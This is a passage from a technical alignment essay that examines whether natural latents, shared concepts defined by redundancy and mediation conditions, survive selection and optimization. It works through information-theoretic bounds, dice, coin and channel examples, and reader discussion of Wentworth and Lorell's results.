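Another reader imagined a world where everyone wants plenty of food for themselves and doesn't care whether others starve. They could still all agree to build a machine that feeds everybody. Carlsmith thinks something like this explains much of ordinary life, where people with different values get along partly because checks and balances keep any one of them from taking over. He adds that this is only limited comfort because AI may upset the balance, and that good values still need enough power behind them to protect them.

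### Extending a concept on purpose

A concept that doesn't cover an extreme case can still be extended to cover it. Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the "web of connotations" for the surgery example, has worked on how an AI might do this well. He calls this skill "concept extrapolation" or "value generalisation".

An agent states its goals in terms of features of its model, such as money, lives or happiness. Armstrong says the model splinters when the world changes so much that those features no longer describe it well, and the old goals may then have no definite meaning. For example, nobody has defined "prevent human suffering" for imperfect copies of human minds or for hive minds, though people have some idea of how to extend it. Armstrong thinks there may be no single best extension, but there are many terrible ones, which an AI could learn to avoid.

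When physicists successfully extended the concept of force to very fast particles, they could test the new formula by experiment. There may be no such test for extending our values. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's point that reality "hits back" at a wrong belief but not at goals that fit the familiar cases and go wrong elsewhere.

The two natural latent conditions can't replace that check. In the gambler's magnet example, "the bias of the die" could mean how the die would roll on an ordinary table, or how it will roll tonight with the magnet on. Both meanings match the old concept for every die rolled before there were magnets, so they have the same naturality error under the base distribution. To choose between them, you have to know what the concept is for. A manufacturer testing the die for defects needs the first meaning, while a player deciding whether to bet needs the second.

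An AI would also have to notice that a choice had come up. Disagreement among the observables is one warning, as when a dissolved patient has no cancerous cells but is dead. But a gradual change in what people find acceptable might produce none, because their opinions, behaviour and institutions could all change together.

Someone then has to judge which extension is better, and Armstrong acknowledges that this judgment is hard to protect. An AI might ask for the uncoerced opinion of a well-informed person. Holding a gun to the person's head is clearly coercion, but we would want an AI to say "do this or your child dies, no time to explain" if it was true and the AI hadn't created the danger or let it develop. Armstrong expects situations to arise in which people don't yet have criteria for what counts as pressure or trickery. An AI that was faithful to our present concepts could push us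 into those situations without doing anything it recognized as pressure. It would therefore need to extend the concept of coercion before it could rely on our answers about any other concept.

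## How much selection the two conditions survive

The median of a batch of coin flips is calculated the same way for every batch, whereas people may never agree on what counts as coercion in an unfamiliar case. When a latent is defined as clearly as the median, one can work out how much selection it takes to break redundancy or mediation. Wentworth and Lorell don't give bounds for selection, but the bounds follow from standard inequalities in a few lines. Redundancy withstands selection better than mediation does, because selection can magnify an existing redundancy error but can't create one, while even mild selection can destroy perfect mediation.

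### Redundancy

Let P be the base distribution and Q the distribution after selection. The selection ratio is k, so no combination of latent and observable values is more than k times as likely under Q as under P.

Suppose an observer sees Xᵢ and then learns that the latent has the value λ. The surprisal of this value,

log₂ [1 / P(λ | xᵢ)],

is zero if Xᵢ had already made λ certain, and it is large if λ seemed unlikely given Xᵢ. The redundancy error is the average surprisal, which is at most ε under the base distribution. After selection,

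H_Q(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ Σ Q(λ, xᵢ) log₂ [1 / P(λ | xᵢ)] ≤ k · Σ P(λ, xᵢ) log₂ [1 / P(λ | xᵢ)] ≤ kε.

The first step holds because outdated probabilities never give a lower average surprisal than the correct ones. The second step holds because surprisal is never negative, so multiplying each weight by at most k multiplies the sum by at most k. Selection therefore multiplies the redundancy error by at most the selection ratio, the same bound that applies to a quantilizer's hidden costs.

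The middle expression is the average surprisal of an observer who still uses the probabilities from before selection, so the bound also applies to an observer who doesn't know that selection took place.

The argument needs a discrete latent. For a continuous one, P(λ | xᵢ) is a density, which can exceed 1 and make the surprisal negative. Large negative terms could then cancel large positive ones in the base average, and selection could remove the negative ones. Rounding the latent to discrete values avoids this.

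If redundancy is exact, ε is zero, so the bound is zero for every k. States in which two observables imply different values of the latent have zero probability under P, and reweighting P cannot give them positive probability.

Carol's median, with its error of 0.058 bits, shows what happens when redundancy is only approximate. Suppose someone keeps only the cases in which her second batch of 1,000 flips has between 470 and 530 heads. Every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely beforehand, so this keeps 61 cases in 1,001, or about 6 percent. The selection ratio is 16.4 and the bound is

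16.4 × 0.058 ≈ 0.95 bits.

A normal approximation gives the actual error. If the second batch has 500 + d heads, the number of heads in the first batch is distributed around a mean close to 500 + d, with a standard deviation of about 22. Half the variance comes from the flips and half from uncertainty about the bias. When d is 0, the first batch's median is equally likely to be heads or tails, so its uncertainty is one bit. When d is 30, the first batch has a 91 percent chance of a majority of heads, which leaves 0.44 bits of uncertainty. The average over the whole range is about 0.78 bits.

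The bound would be exact if the selected 6 percent of cases contained all of the original error. They contain about four fifths of it, so the bound is only slightly too high.

At a selection ratio of about 17, the bound for Carol's median reaches 1 bit, the most uncertainty a latent with two values can have, so beyond that ratio it guarantees nothing. This weakness comes from the median, which splits a continuous range of coins at an arbitrary point. Suppose instead that Carol's coins come in only two kinds, one landing heads 40 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, and the latent is the kind of coin. A batch of 1,000 flips then leaves only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits of uncertainty about the kind. Even if someone kept only one case in 100 million, by any rule, the error would be at most 0.04 bits. The gap between the kinds protects the latent because it leaves very few borderline cases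 to select.

### Why the selection ratio matters

Researchers who train language models usually measure optimization by KL divergence, which averages the change in log probability between the distributions before and after. The redundancy bound uses the largest increase in any probability, and the two measures can differ greatly.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used the formula

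log n − (n − 1)/n

for the KL divergence that results from keeping the best of n samples. Its largest search had n = 60,000, which comes to about 10 nats, or 14 bits. The selection ratio is at most 60,000. A latent would need a redundancy error below about 0.0000017 bits in the base distribution to guarantee an error under 0.1 bits after such a search.

Reinforcement learning can reach a far higher selection ratio with the same KL divergence. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) describes the distribution with the highest expected reward within a KL limit. Each output's probability is its base probability times exp(β × reward), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. β sets how strongly the reward counts.

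Suppose a latent works perfectly except in one state in a million, where 10 bits of it are missing. Suppose also that a faulty reward is 1 in those bad states and 0 everywhere else. With a KL limit of 9 bits, reinforcement learning can put half of all outputs in the bad states, for an average error of about 5 bits. A best-of-n search with the same KL divergence draws about 1,360 samples and ends up in a bad state at most 0.14 percent of the time, for an average error of about 0.014 bits.

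*Scaling Laws* warns against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods. It found that reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimization, and it notes that a small but well-targeted change can greatly alter behaviour while adding little KL. A natural latent is vulnerable to such a change because its failures may all lie in a few rare states.

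### How selection creates dependence

Mediation can fail even if it was perfect to begin with. Two fair dice share no information, so a latent with a single constant value trivially mediates between them. If someone keeps only the throws that total at least 11, three outcomes remain: (5, 6), (6, 5) and (6, 6). Anyone who sees a 5 on the first die now knows that the second die shows a 6, while a 6 on the first die leaves the second equally likely to be a 5 or a 6. The information they share is

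I(X₁; X₂) = H(X₁) + H(X₂) − H(X₁, X₂) = 0.918 + 0.918 − 1.585 ≈ 0.25 bits.

This is Berkson's paradox, which the statistician Joseph Berkson described in hospital patients in 1946. A patient without diabetes must be in hospital for some other reason, and so is more likely than an average person to have, say, an inflamed gallbladder. Someone who studied only hospital patients might conclude that diabetes protects the gallbladder. Epidemiologists also call the effect collider bias.

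The selection needn't be strict or deliberate. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* (Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues, 2025) examines a long-running study of families in Avon in the UK. Across the whole study, a mother's education had no clear association with the sex of her child, as one would expect. But only 22 percent of the sons took part in a follow-up questionnaire at age 20, compared with 36 percent of the daughters, and among those who took part the association was strong (p = 0.000016). This is probably because the child's sex and the mother's education together influenced who took part.

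Before selection, the constant latent for the two dice was both a mediator and redundant, so it was a natural latent. Keeping only totals of at least 11 leaves the dice with no exact natural latent, because the three remaining cells of the table form a single block in which the dice are not independent.

A different rule can create a new natural latent. If someone keeps only throws that total 7, each die determines the other, and the six remaining cells form six separate blocks. The number on the first die is now an exact natural latent because it can be worked out from either die. An optimizer that selects for a relationship between the parts can therefore make an old summary useless and create a new natural latent.

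### The cost of selection in bits

Wentworth and Lorell prove a general rule called factorization transfer. If some distribution satisfies mediation exactly and has a KL divergence of at most ε from the actual distribution, then the actual distribution satisfies mediation with an error of at most ε.

To apply the rule to selection, suppose that a latent mediates perfectly under P and that someone keeps a fraction δ of cases. Every remaining case becomes 1/δ times as likely, so the KL divergence of Q from P is exactly log₂(1/δ). The mediation error after selection is therefore at most

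log₂(1/δ).

More generally, it is at most log₂ k bits for any selection ratio k. This limit is 1 bit when selection keeps half the cases and about 20 bits when it keeps one in a million.

The proof of the rule discards some terms that can't be negative. Keeping them shows where the bits of selection go:

D(Q ‖ P) = (change in the latent's distribution) + (change in each observable's distribution, given the latent) + (mediation error).

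Keeping only throws of two dice that total at least 11 leaves one throw in 12, which is 3.58 bits of selection. Of these, 3.33 bits come from high numbers becoming more likely on each die, and only 0.25 from dependence between the dice. Keeping only totals of exactly 7 is 2.58 bits of selection. Each number on each die is still as likely as before, so all 2.58 bits come from dependence and the bound is exact.

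How much a given target damages mediation depends on the population the optimizer searches. Suppose the target is at least 1,100 heads in 2,000 flips. If the coins' biases are spread evenly over all possible values, 45 percent of cases qualify and the mediation error can't exceed 1.15 bits. Most of the selection just picks coins that favour heads, which damages mediation less than selecting for lucky flips. If every coin is fair, the optimizer can only select for lucky flips, so only about one case in 236,000 qualifies and the limit rises to 17.9 bits.

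The logarithmic bound also requires mediation to be exact before selection. Suppose that on one evening in a million, the person rolling a fair die copies the first batch of 1,000 rolls as the second instead of rolling again. The copying adds only about 0.0026 bits to the average mediation error. But someone who selects pairs of identical batches will find only copies, since separately rolled batches would essentially never match. The two batches then share all 2,585 bits of information in a thousand rolls, far more than the 20 bits that the logarithmic bound allows. When mediation is approximate, selection can magnify the existing error about k times, as it does with redundancy, and can also add new dependence.

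When a latent has many observables, selection affects each one less on average. Holenstein's *Parallel Repetition* uses a similar inequality to study games in which two players answer many questions at once without communicating, and asks how much knowing that the players won some rounds changes the odds in the others. If the variables are independent before selection, selecting for an event of probability δ changes their individual distributions by at most log₂(1/δ) bits in total. The paper also extends this result to variables that are independent given another variable, which is what mediation requires.

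The same reasoning limits how much dependence selection can create between observables. Suppose that 1,000 observables are independent given the latent, and selection keeps one case in a million, which amounts to about 20 bits. If we divide the observables into 500 pairs, the members of a pair share at most 0.04 bits on average once the latent is known. Because this is an average, an optimizer that targets one pair could still use all 20 bits on it.

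A safeguard that tests every pair of variables for a new correlation can also miss dependence completely. *Strong Parallel Repetition for Unique Games on Small Set Expanders* (2021) gives the example of random bits selected so that their exclusive-or is zero. For 20 fair coins, this means keeping only the cases with an even number of heads, which are half of all cases. Any 19 of the coins are still independent, so no pair is correlated, but those 19 together determine the last one.

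### Selection that leaves mediation intact

Two kinds of selection do no damage to exact mediation, however strong they are.

One is selection on the latent alone. Suppose a gambler X-rays a crate of dice to find where the lead sits, and chooses one on that basis without rolling any. The choice multiplies the probability of each bias by some weight w(λ):

Q(λ, x₁, x₂) ∝ w(λ) P(λ) · P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ).

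The last two factors are unchanged, so the batches are still independent given the bias. Redundancy can get worse, as it does when someone chooses Carol's fairest coins, but by no more than the factor k.

The other kind is a soft reweighting in which each observable contributes separately. Suppose each observable has its own score, s₁(x₁) or s₂(x₂), and selection multiplies the probability of each case by the exponential of the total score. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

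Q(λ, x₁, x₂) ∝ P(λ) · [P(x₁ | λ) e^{s₁(x₁)}] · [P(x₂ | λ) e^{s₂(x₂)}].

For each value of the latent, one bracket depends only on X₁ and the other only on X₂, so X₁ and X₂ are still independent given the latent.

A hard threshold on the same sum does not have this property. The following table compares three ways of selecting two fair dice for a high total:

| Selection | Average total | Selection ratio | Information the dice share |
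|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only totals of at least 11 | 11.33 | 12 | 0.25 bits |
| Keep the best of 12 throws | 10.80 | 10.3 | 0.04 bits |
| Make each number on a die 4 times as likely as the one below it | 11.34 | 20.3 | 0 bits |

The threshold makes the dice dependent, because a low number on one requires a high number on the other. The soft rule reaches the same average total by making high numbers more likely on each die independently. This creates no dependence, but some throws total less than 11. The soft rule also has a higher selection ratio, because it makes a double six especially likely. A latent with imperfect redundancy could therefore do worse under the soft rule, even though mediation holds better.

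Gkatzionis and colleagues prove a closely related result for medical studies. If the probability that a person enters a study is a function of X times a function of Y, selection doesn't change the odds ratio between X and a yes-or-no outcome Y. If X and Y also interact in their effect on selection, the log odds ratio shifts by exactly the size of the interaction term. In simulations with other selection rules, including one that kept people whose score was either very high or very low, some bias usually remained even when the rule had no interaction. The bias grew as the rule kept fewer people.

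At least in theory, reinforcement learning applies the soft kind of reweighting to language models. Balasundaram and Rameshwar study a simplified model whose output is a Markov chain, so each step depends only on the one before. The total reward is a sum of scores for pairs of neighbouring steps. They prove that the optimized distribution is also a Markov chain, although its transition probabilities may vary with position in the text. The current step therefore still mediates between everything before and after it. A reward that depends on the whole text, such as a bonus for an ending that matches the opening, need not preserve this.

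### Hard thresholds with many parts

Hard and soft selection differ less in one respect when there are many parts. Cator and Ferrari (2025), in *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables*, consider a long list of independent variables and keep only the cases in which their sum exceeds a high threshold. Under some technical conditions, any fixed small set of the variables ends up behaving as it would under soft selection. With thousands of dice, each one has to make up for almost none of a low roll on any other.

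But natural latents usually need large batches, and the theorem covers only a fixed, small number of variables. Suppose Carol flips a coin that she knows is fair in two batches of 1,000, and keeps only the cases with at least 1,100 heads in total. In those cases, any two individual flips share less than a millionth of a bit, but the numbers of heads in the two batches share about 1.9 bits and have a correlation of about −0.92. This is because nearly all the remaining cases only just pass the threshold, so if the first batch has 570 heads, the second probably has a little over 530.

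A soft rule that gives each head a weight of 11/9 makes every flip land heads 55 percent of the time. It produces 1,100 heads on average, and the batches share no information.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar's comparison of best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning leaves a similar gap. They prove that the KL divergence between the two methods' output distributions, divided by the length of the text, goes to zero as the text gets longer, if n grows exponentially with the length. A total divergence of a few bits would vanish from that ratio but could still spoil mediation between the first half of a text and the second. For a single step, they show that the two methods agree exactly only if the rewards follow one particular exponential curve.

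### States outside the base distribution

Both bounds depend on how much more likely each state becomes. If an optimizer builds a state that had zero probability under P, the selection ratio is infinite. The KL divergence is also infinite, because the logarithm of a positive number divided by zero is infinite by the usual convention, which *Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy* (2026) also adopts. Even an error of zero under P then gives no guarantee, because zero times infinity has no definite value, and a latent that is exactly redundant under P can fail completely in the new state.

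Selection also preserves the rule for inferring the latent from data. The rule still assigns every previously possible record of rolls its old probabilities for the bias, even if they are out of date. But if the gambler swaps in a ten-sided die and rolls a 9, the rule gives no probabilities for the bias, because the base distribution contains no record with a 9. Someone has to decide how to extend the concept to such records before any error can be measured.

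If the latent has a value in the new states, rare interventions can do only limited damage to redundancy. A latent with 1,024 possible values has at most 10 bits of uncertainty. An optimizer that intervenes in 1 percent of cases therefore adds at most 0.1 bits to the average error, plus about 0.08 bits for the uncertainty over whether it intervened. An optimizer that intervenes every time can produce the full 10 bits of error.

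Giving every conceivable state some tiny probability would make the bounds finite but not useful. If we treat a refrigerator that creates a 1 percent temperature difference in the helium as a very lucky search through ordinary gas, the bound on the mediation error is about 1.3 trillion bits. A heater would get an equally useless bound, although temperature is still natural in the heated gas, so we can't tell from the size of the bound which machine makes temperature stop being natural.

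## What the theorems say when the distribution changes

The bounds on selection apply to a single latent as the distribution changes. One can also start with two distributions, find a natural latent for each, and check whether the two latents contain the same information. The distributions might represent two people's slightly different expectations, or one world before and after optimization. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to prove that similar distributions have similar natural latents. In June 2024, Wentworth posted a counterexample, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*.

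### A channel that probably works

A channel takes in a million random bits, X₁, and outputs a million bits, X₂. If the channel works, X₂ is a copy of X₁. If it is broken, X₂ is a million fresh random bits. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, to the channel being broken. Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

Call Alice's distribution P and Bob's Q. Under P the output nearly always matches the input, and each matching pair is about 2⁵⁰ times as likely under P as under Q. So

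D(P ‖ Q) ≈ log₂ 2⁵⁰ = 50 bits.

Nearly all the pairs Bob expects are mismatched, and each mismatched pair is about 2⁵⁰ times as likely under Q as under P. So the divergence in the other direction is also about 50 bits.

Alice's natural latent is the message itself, Λ = X₁. It mediates exactly, and the input determines it exactly. The output determines it too unless the channel is broken, in which case a million bits are missing:

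H(X₁ | X₂) ≈ 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 ≈ 2⁻³⁰ bits.

Bob's natural latent is a constant. It is exactly redundant, and its mediation error is also about 2⁻³⁰ bits, because the input and output share information only in the rare case where the channel works. Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none, even though both satisfy the conditions for a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit.

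Longer messages and smaller probabilities widen the gap. If each agent gives the other's channel a probability of 2⁻ⁿ and the message is 2^(n/2) bits long, the naturality errors shrink to about 2^(−n/2). The divergence is n bits, but the latents differ by 2^(n/2) bits. So no theorem can limit the difference between two natural latents to a fixed multiple of the divergence between their distributions, however small the naturality errors are.

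The theorem that a mediator determines any redundant latent still holds, because it compares latents under a single distribution. Alice's latent fails the redundancy condition by nearly a million bits under Bob's distribution, and Bob's latent fails the mediation condition by about as much under Alice's.

### Fifty bits of selection

Keeping the best of 2⁵⁰ samples also produces a divergence of about 50 bits. Suppose Bob is right about the channel, and someone draws 2⁵⁰ pairs from his distribution and keeps the one whose output best matches its input. There is a 63 percent chance that the channel worked in at least one of the draws. With eight times as many draws, the chance is above 99.9 percent, and the selected pair is almost certainly one that Alice would have expected. An optimizer can produce this result by selection alone because both distributions give some probability to every pair.

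The mediation error of Bob's empty latent rises from a billionth of a bit to about a million bits, a factor of roughly 2⁵⁰. Selecting mismatched pairs from Alice's distribution raises the redundancy error of her latent in the same way, so the kε bound on redundancy error can't be improved in general.

The copied batches of die rolls posed the same problem with far fewer than a quadrillion samples. One evening in a million produced a copy, so a search through five million evenings would nearly always find one. A search through 60,000 evenings, the largest number of samples in the reward-model experiments, would have about a 6 percent chance of finding one.

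### Whether concepts ought to jump

Readers of the post disagreed about whether the counterexample reveals a defect. One saw no reason to expect small updates to have small effects, and imagined a paper with an experiment that decides between two rival theories of how to predict neural activity. The paper might be short, but researchers who read it would start dividing up the brain differently, whether they were convinced by the abstract and the authors' names, by the full procedure, or by raw data and a replication. These contain very different numbers of bits but lead to the same change of concepts.

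Another reader raised a concern about AI alignment, where natural latents were meant to help identify which concept people are referring to. Someone replied that the agents in the example "legitimately live in very epistemically different worlds", and that this is probably not true of two systems with slightly different training data, or of people and language models.

One reader suggested a third comparison, with phase changes. Ice and water are described by different variables, so a theory in which natural latents never jumped would be wrong. The reader would still feel more comfortable if the points where concepts jump took up very little of the space of possibilities. That is less comforting when an optimizer is involved, because selection can find even broken channels, which have a probability of only 2⁻⁵⁰ under Alice's distribution.

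The comparison with phase changes is persuasive for prediction, since anyone predicting a broken channel should stop using Alice's latent. It doesn't help someone who has already told an optimizer to preserve the message and must now decide what that means when the output is noise.

The choice of distance is also disputable. KL divergence ignores what either agent could do in the other's world. The reader with the neuroscience example proposed counting two distributions as close if the same policies work well in both, which requires a distance that takes interventions into account. Alice's and Bob's distributions would then be far apart, since she would use the channel to send messages and he would have it repaired. The post concedes that a small KL divergence may not mean that two distributions are close, but defends keeping the measure because it fits with information theory and thermodynamics.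 A distance based on interventions might fix the theorem for two observers. It would probably help very little with an optimizer, because the theorem wouldn't cover large changes, and the changes that break a concept would count as large.

The most useful suggestion in the comments was that a realistic agent would keep one theory of the working channel and another of the broken one, each with its own latent. It would weight these theories by probability rather than derive a single latent from such a mixture.

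That suggestion can be made into a single latent that equals the message when the output matches the input and "none" when it doesn't. Given a message, both strings are fixed. Given "none", they are nearly independent, so mediation holds almost perfectly. Someone who sees only one string knows what the message would be, but not whether the channel worked. The redundancy error is therefore at most one bit whatever the probability that the channel works, even if selection turns Bob's world entirely into Alice's.

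The latent survives because both channels were among the hypotheses from the start. But if someone rewires the channel to flip every bit, the output never matches the input, the latent is always "none", and the two strings share a million bits that the latent doesn't explain.

### A latent built by resampling

Wentworth's post also describes a general way to build sturdier latents, which is to draw a new value for each observable from its distribution given all the others and use the set of new draws, X′, as the latent. For the channel, X₁′ is a guess at the input based on the output, and X₂′ a guess at the output based on the input. Alice's guesses nearly always reproduce the message, while Bob's are nearly always noise.

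The two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but Alice and Bob nearly agree on what each value of the latent would mean. If Bob learned that both halves of X′ were the same million-bit string, he too would conclude that the channel had copied its input, because a coincidence that long is far less likely than a working channel.

An addition to the post from July 2024 proves a bound for any two distributions over n observables:

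E_P[ D( P[X′ | X] ‖ Q[X′ | X] ) ] ≤ n · D(P ‖ Q).

The left side measures how differently the two agents would assign the latent after seeing the same observables. Each observable gets a separate draw, so the left side is a sum of n terms. The term for Xᵢ is the average divergence between P's and Q's predictions of Xᵢ given everything else. By the chain rule, D(P ‖ Q) equals that term plus the divergence between P and Q over everything else. This second divergence can't be negative, so each term is at most D(P ‖ Q).

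The bound for the channel is 2 × 50 = 100 bits. The example reaches this bound because Alice and Bob have exactly the same expectations about each string on its own.

The post calls the bound mediocre because of the factor n. With 1,000 observables and the same 50 bits of divergence, the bound would be 50,000 bits. One remedy is to use only a few observables at a time, which the post considers fine for many purposes. A better proof might also reduce the factor, since the existing proof discards a quantity that is usually much larger than the one it bounds.

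If an optimizer picks the best of 60,000 samples, the result limits the shift in the resampled latent over two observables to at most about 29 bits. That is small compared with a million bits, but an observer who still uses the old distribution might give the new latent's actual value a probability of only one in 500 million. The bound limits how surprised the observer can be, which is much weaker than guaranteeing that the old concept still fits.

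### Mixtures of known settings

A second result, from August 2024, began with a puzzle about colour. The redness of a marker may be a natural latent over parts of the marker, and the redness of a car may be one over parts of the car. What makes them both redness? *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* supplies some mathematics for the answer. It takes distributions P₁, …, P_k over the same observables and mixes them with weights α₁, …, α_k:

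P[X] = Σⱼ αⱼ Pⱼ[X].

The latent has one fixed rule for reading it from the observables, whichever component they came from. If its naturality over the mixture is robust to changes in the weights, the theorem says that the latent is also natural over each component, with an error of at most

ε / αⱼ.

With the rule fixed, the mixture's redundancy error is at least the weighted average of its components' redundancy errors. Since none of these errors is negative, a component with a weight of one tenth can have at most ten times the mixture's error.

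One reader's example, which drew the reply "Nailed it", is a trading firm that averages several models of closing share prices. The firm finds some "market factors" that it can estimate equally well from either half of an alphabetical list of companies, and the individual prices are nearly independent once those factors are known. If this remains true however the firm weights its models, every model must take the market factors into account. If an intern has contributed a model that draws each price at random, giving that model more weight will break the pattern.

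Mediation is harder, and the post gives two meanings of "robust". Under the stronger one, the error stays below ε for every choice of weights, including those that give one component all the weight, so each component's error is also below ε. Under the weaker one, the error is flat, meaning that small changes in the weights don't change it to first order. The post's proof is meant to give the same bound of ε/αⱼ in that case, but flatness at a single set of weights isn't enough to establish it.

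Suppose one channel copies a random bit, another reverses it, and each has a weight of one half. Over the mixture, the output is independent of the input, so the empty latent is exactly natural. Its mediation error is zero, and since it can't go lower, it is also flat. The theorem would then give an error of zero for each channel, but in each channel the input and output share a full bit. (The proof goes wrong where it treats an average over one component as an average over another.)

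The empty latent fails at other weights, and with weights of 40 and 60 percent it is off by about 0.03 bits. If a latent mediates exactly at three different weights of a two-component mixture, it mediates exactly at every weight, because exact mediation is a quadratic equation in the weight and a quadratic with three roots is zero everywhere.

To apply the theorem to an optimizer, let one component of the mixture be ordinary conditions and another be the conditions the optimizer creates. Suppose a latent has a redundancy error of 0.001 bits over the mixture. If the optimized conditions make up a tenth of the mixture, the error there is at most 0.01 bits. If they make up a millionth, the bound is 1,000 bits, which guarantees nothing for most latents. Alice's latent has an error of 2⁻³⁰ bits and the broken channel has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, so the bound is about a million bits, and the actual error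 is close to that. Conditions that were never in the mixture have a weight of zero, so the theorem gives no bound for them.

So the theorem is useful mainly to people who have already seen a fair amount of what the optimizer will do. They can use it to rule out unsuitable concepts before giving them to an optimizer as goals. For example, anyone who studies ordinary and refrigerated gas in equal amounts will find that a single temperature is not a natural latent over the mixture. Adding heated gas would not reveal this problem, so someone has to think of including refrigerated gas.

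Another reader illustrated the filter with a collection that is 99 percent cars and 1 percent apples. A latent that is approximately natural over this collection may describe little except cars. Requiring the latent to work for every weighting of cars and apples removes whatever is peculiar to either, and leaves redness if everything in the collection is red. The reader hoped that this latent would also work for red ink. It might, but the theorem doesn't cover ink because ink wasn't in the mixture.

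### Descriptions instead of probabilities

Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 translation theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires the agents to agree exactly about the observables. One reader pointed out that a version for approximate agreement would be valuable because it would imply that some of a superintelligence's concepts must translate into ours wherever it predicts only slightly better than people do. One of the authors replied that the theorems are not always robust to small disagreements. Another reader imagined sending an AI out to learn more about the observables, and the same author replied that he would expect the problem to arise with such updates.

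He also pointed to a version he considers robust, which concerns Solomonoff inductors. These idealized learners look for the shortest programs that reproduce their data. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, a customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those", and the bartender brings another drink of the same kind. The puzzle is how they can agree on the kind after so little communication.

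The observables are now fixed strings x₁, …, xₙ, such as records of the drinks in the room. A string Λ mediates if Λ, together with one string of leftover detail per drink, is within ε bits of the shortest joint description of that form. A string Λ′ is redundant if, for each drink alone, Λ′ plus some detail is within ε′ bits of the shortest description of that drink. The theorem then says that

K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

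so a short program can compute the redundant string from the mediating one. If the customer and the bartender each find a string that meets both conditions, each can compute the other's.

The channel shows why a small difference in expectations matters less here. Suppose the input and output match. Bob gives a working channel a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, so a description that uses one needs about 50 extra bits, but it avoids writing out the same million bits twice. Bob therefore arrives at the message as his latent, as Alice does, and the 50 bits add to the error terms. If the strings don't match, both arrive at an empty latent.

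A reader doubted that this gets around the problem, since the two inductors still have to observe the same data. The objection is fair, because this replaces exact agreement about predictions with exact agreement about data. That is a mild assumption for two people in a bar, but an optimizer changes the data. After a search for matching pairs, Alice and Bob will agree that the natural latent of whatever pair survives is the message, rather than the empty latent that suited the pairs before the search.

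The bar example has a similar weakness. The customer can expect the right kind of drink because the bartender takes the shared description and fills in the remaining details with incompressible noise. A bartender who searched for the cheapest liquid that fits the description would be choosing those details on purpose, so the argument wouldn't cover the result. The theorem is also far from practical use, because no program can compute K in general and the constants in the O(·) are of unknown size.

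### The smallest possible errors

*Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, a 2026 post, gives an example that involves no optimization. It starts with a fair bit and a perfect copy of it, for which the bit is an exact natural latent, then replaces the copy with a fresh random bit 1 percent of the time. The two bits still share 0.955 bits of information, but the only variable that can be computed with certainty from each bit separately is a constant. The post calls this "essentially the tiny-mixtures problem", because every combination of the two bits now has nonzero probability.

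Its sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, derives a rule for any latent and any two observables. It uses the looser kind of redundancy error, which ignores irrelevant noise in the latent. For X₁ this is I(Λ; X₂ | X₁), the information about the latent that X₂ adds once X₁ is known. Then

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = [ I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) ] + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

The redundancy errors add up to the bits the latent carries beyond what the observables share, plus the mediation error.

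For observables that follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, the post calculates the best possible trade-off. A latent that mediates exactly must have a redundancy error of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits for at least one of the observables. This minimum approaches half a bit as the observables become nearly identical, but drops to zero when they are exactly identical. The die behaves the same way, because a second batch of rolls doubles the sample and halves the variance of the estimated bias, which adds half a bit of information however long the batches are.

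Allowing a little mediation error makes the redundancy error much smaller. With a correlation of 0.8, the observables share 0.74 bits. Leaving 0.05 bits of that unexplained lowers the redundancy error from 0.42 bits to 0.26. For nearly identical observables, the lowest that both errors can be at once is about a fifth of a bit.

A finely measured quantity such as the die's bias therefore never starts with an error close to zero, and a selection ratio of only five can raise the redundancy bound to a full bit. The missing bit is a small loss when the measurement has many digits, because it concerns the last one. Latents with a gap between their possible values, like Carol's two kinds of coin, avoid this minimum error.

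The sequel's results allow a latent to contain noise. In July 2026, it was still unknown whether a noise-free latent can always do nearly as well, and the hard cases were close to the tiny mixtures. That August, Lorell's computer-checked proof in *Redux* settled the question for two finite observables. A reader then used GPT-5.6 to prove a version for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are. Another calculation showed that the constant for two observables can't be below about 1.948.

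The theorem bounds the sum of the errors. One reader wanted a stronger result, that some noise-free latent always has no more mediation error than the noisy one and only modestly more redundancy error, but this is false. In one counterexample, the data are a random bit and a copy that is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the noisy latent reveals the original bit 1 percent of the time and is otherwise blank. Its redundancy error is about 0.005 bits. Any noise-free latent that mediates at least as well has a total redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, about a hundred times as much. Allowing about 0.005 bits more mediation error removes the problem, because an empty latent then mediates well enough and has no redundancy error.

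Lorell's constant is the same for every finite distribution, including one that an optimizer has reshaped. If a noisy latent is still close to natural after optimization, a noise-free latent that is close to natural also exists, though it may be a different variable from the one people had before.

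## What happens to shared concepts on optimized inputs

Whether a particular concept, such as "cat" or "good answer", survives optimization depends on who uses the concept and which inputs an optimizer can reach, so we can't settle the question with theorems. Experiments with neural networks provide some evidence. Researchers take several networks that agree on ordinary images, sounds or answers, use optimization to produce new examples, and check whether the networks still agree with one another and with people.

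### Images that make networks disagree

In 2015, researchers made "fooling images", which look like noise to people but which a network assigns to a familiar category with high confidence. A fooling image shows that one network departs from human judgment, but not whether other networks do so in the same way. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, instead searched for images that two classifiers label differently, then asked people what they saw.

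Suppose they want an image that classifier A labels as a 7 and classifier B labels as a 3. They start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise

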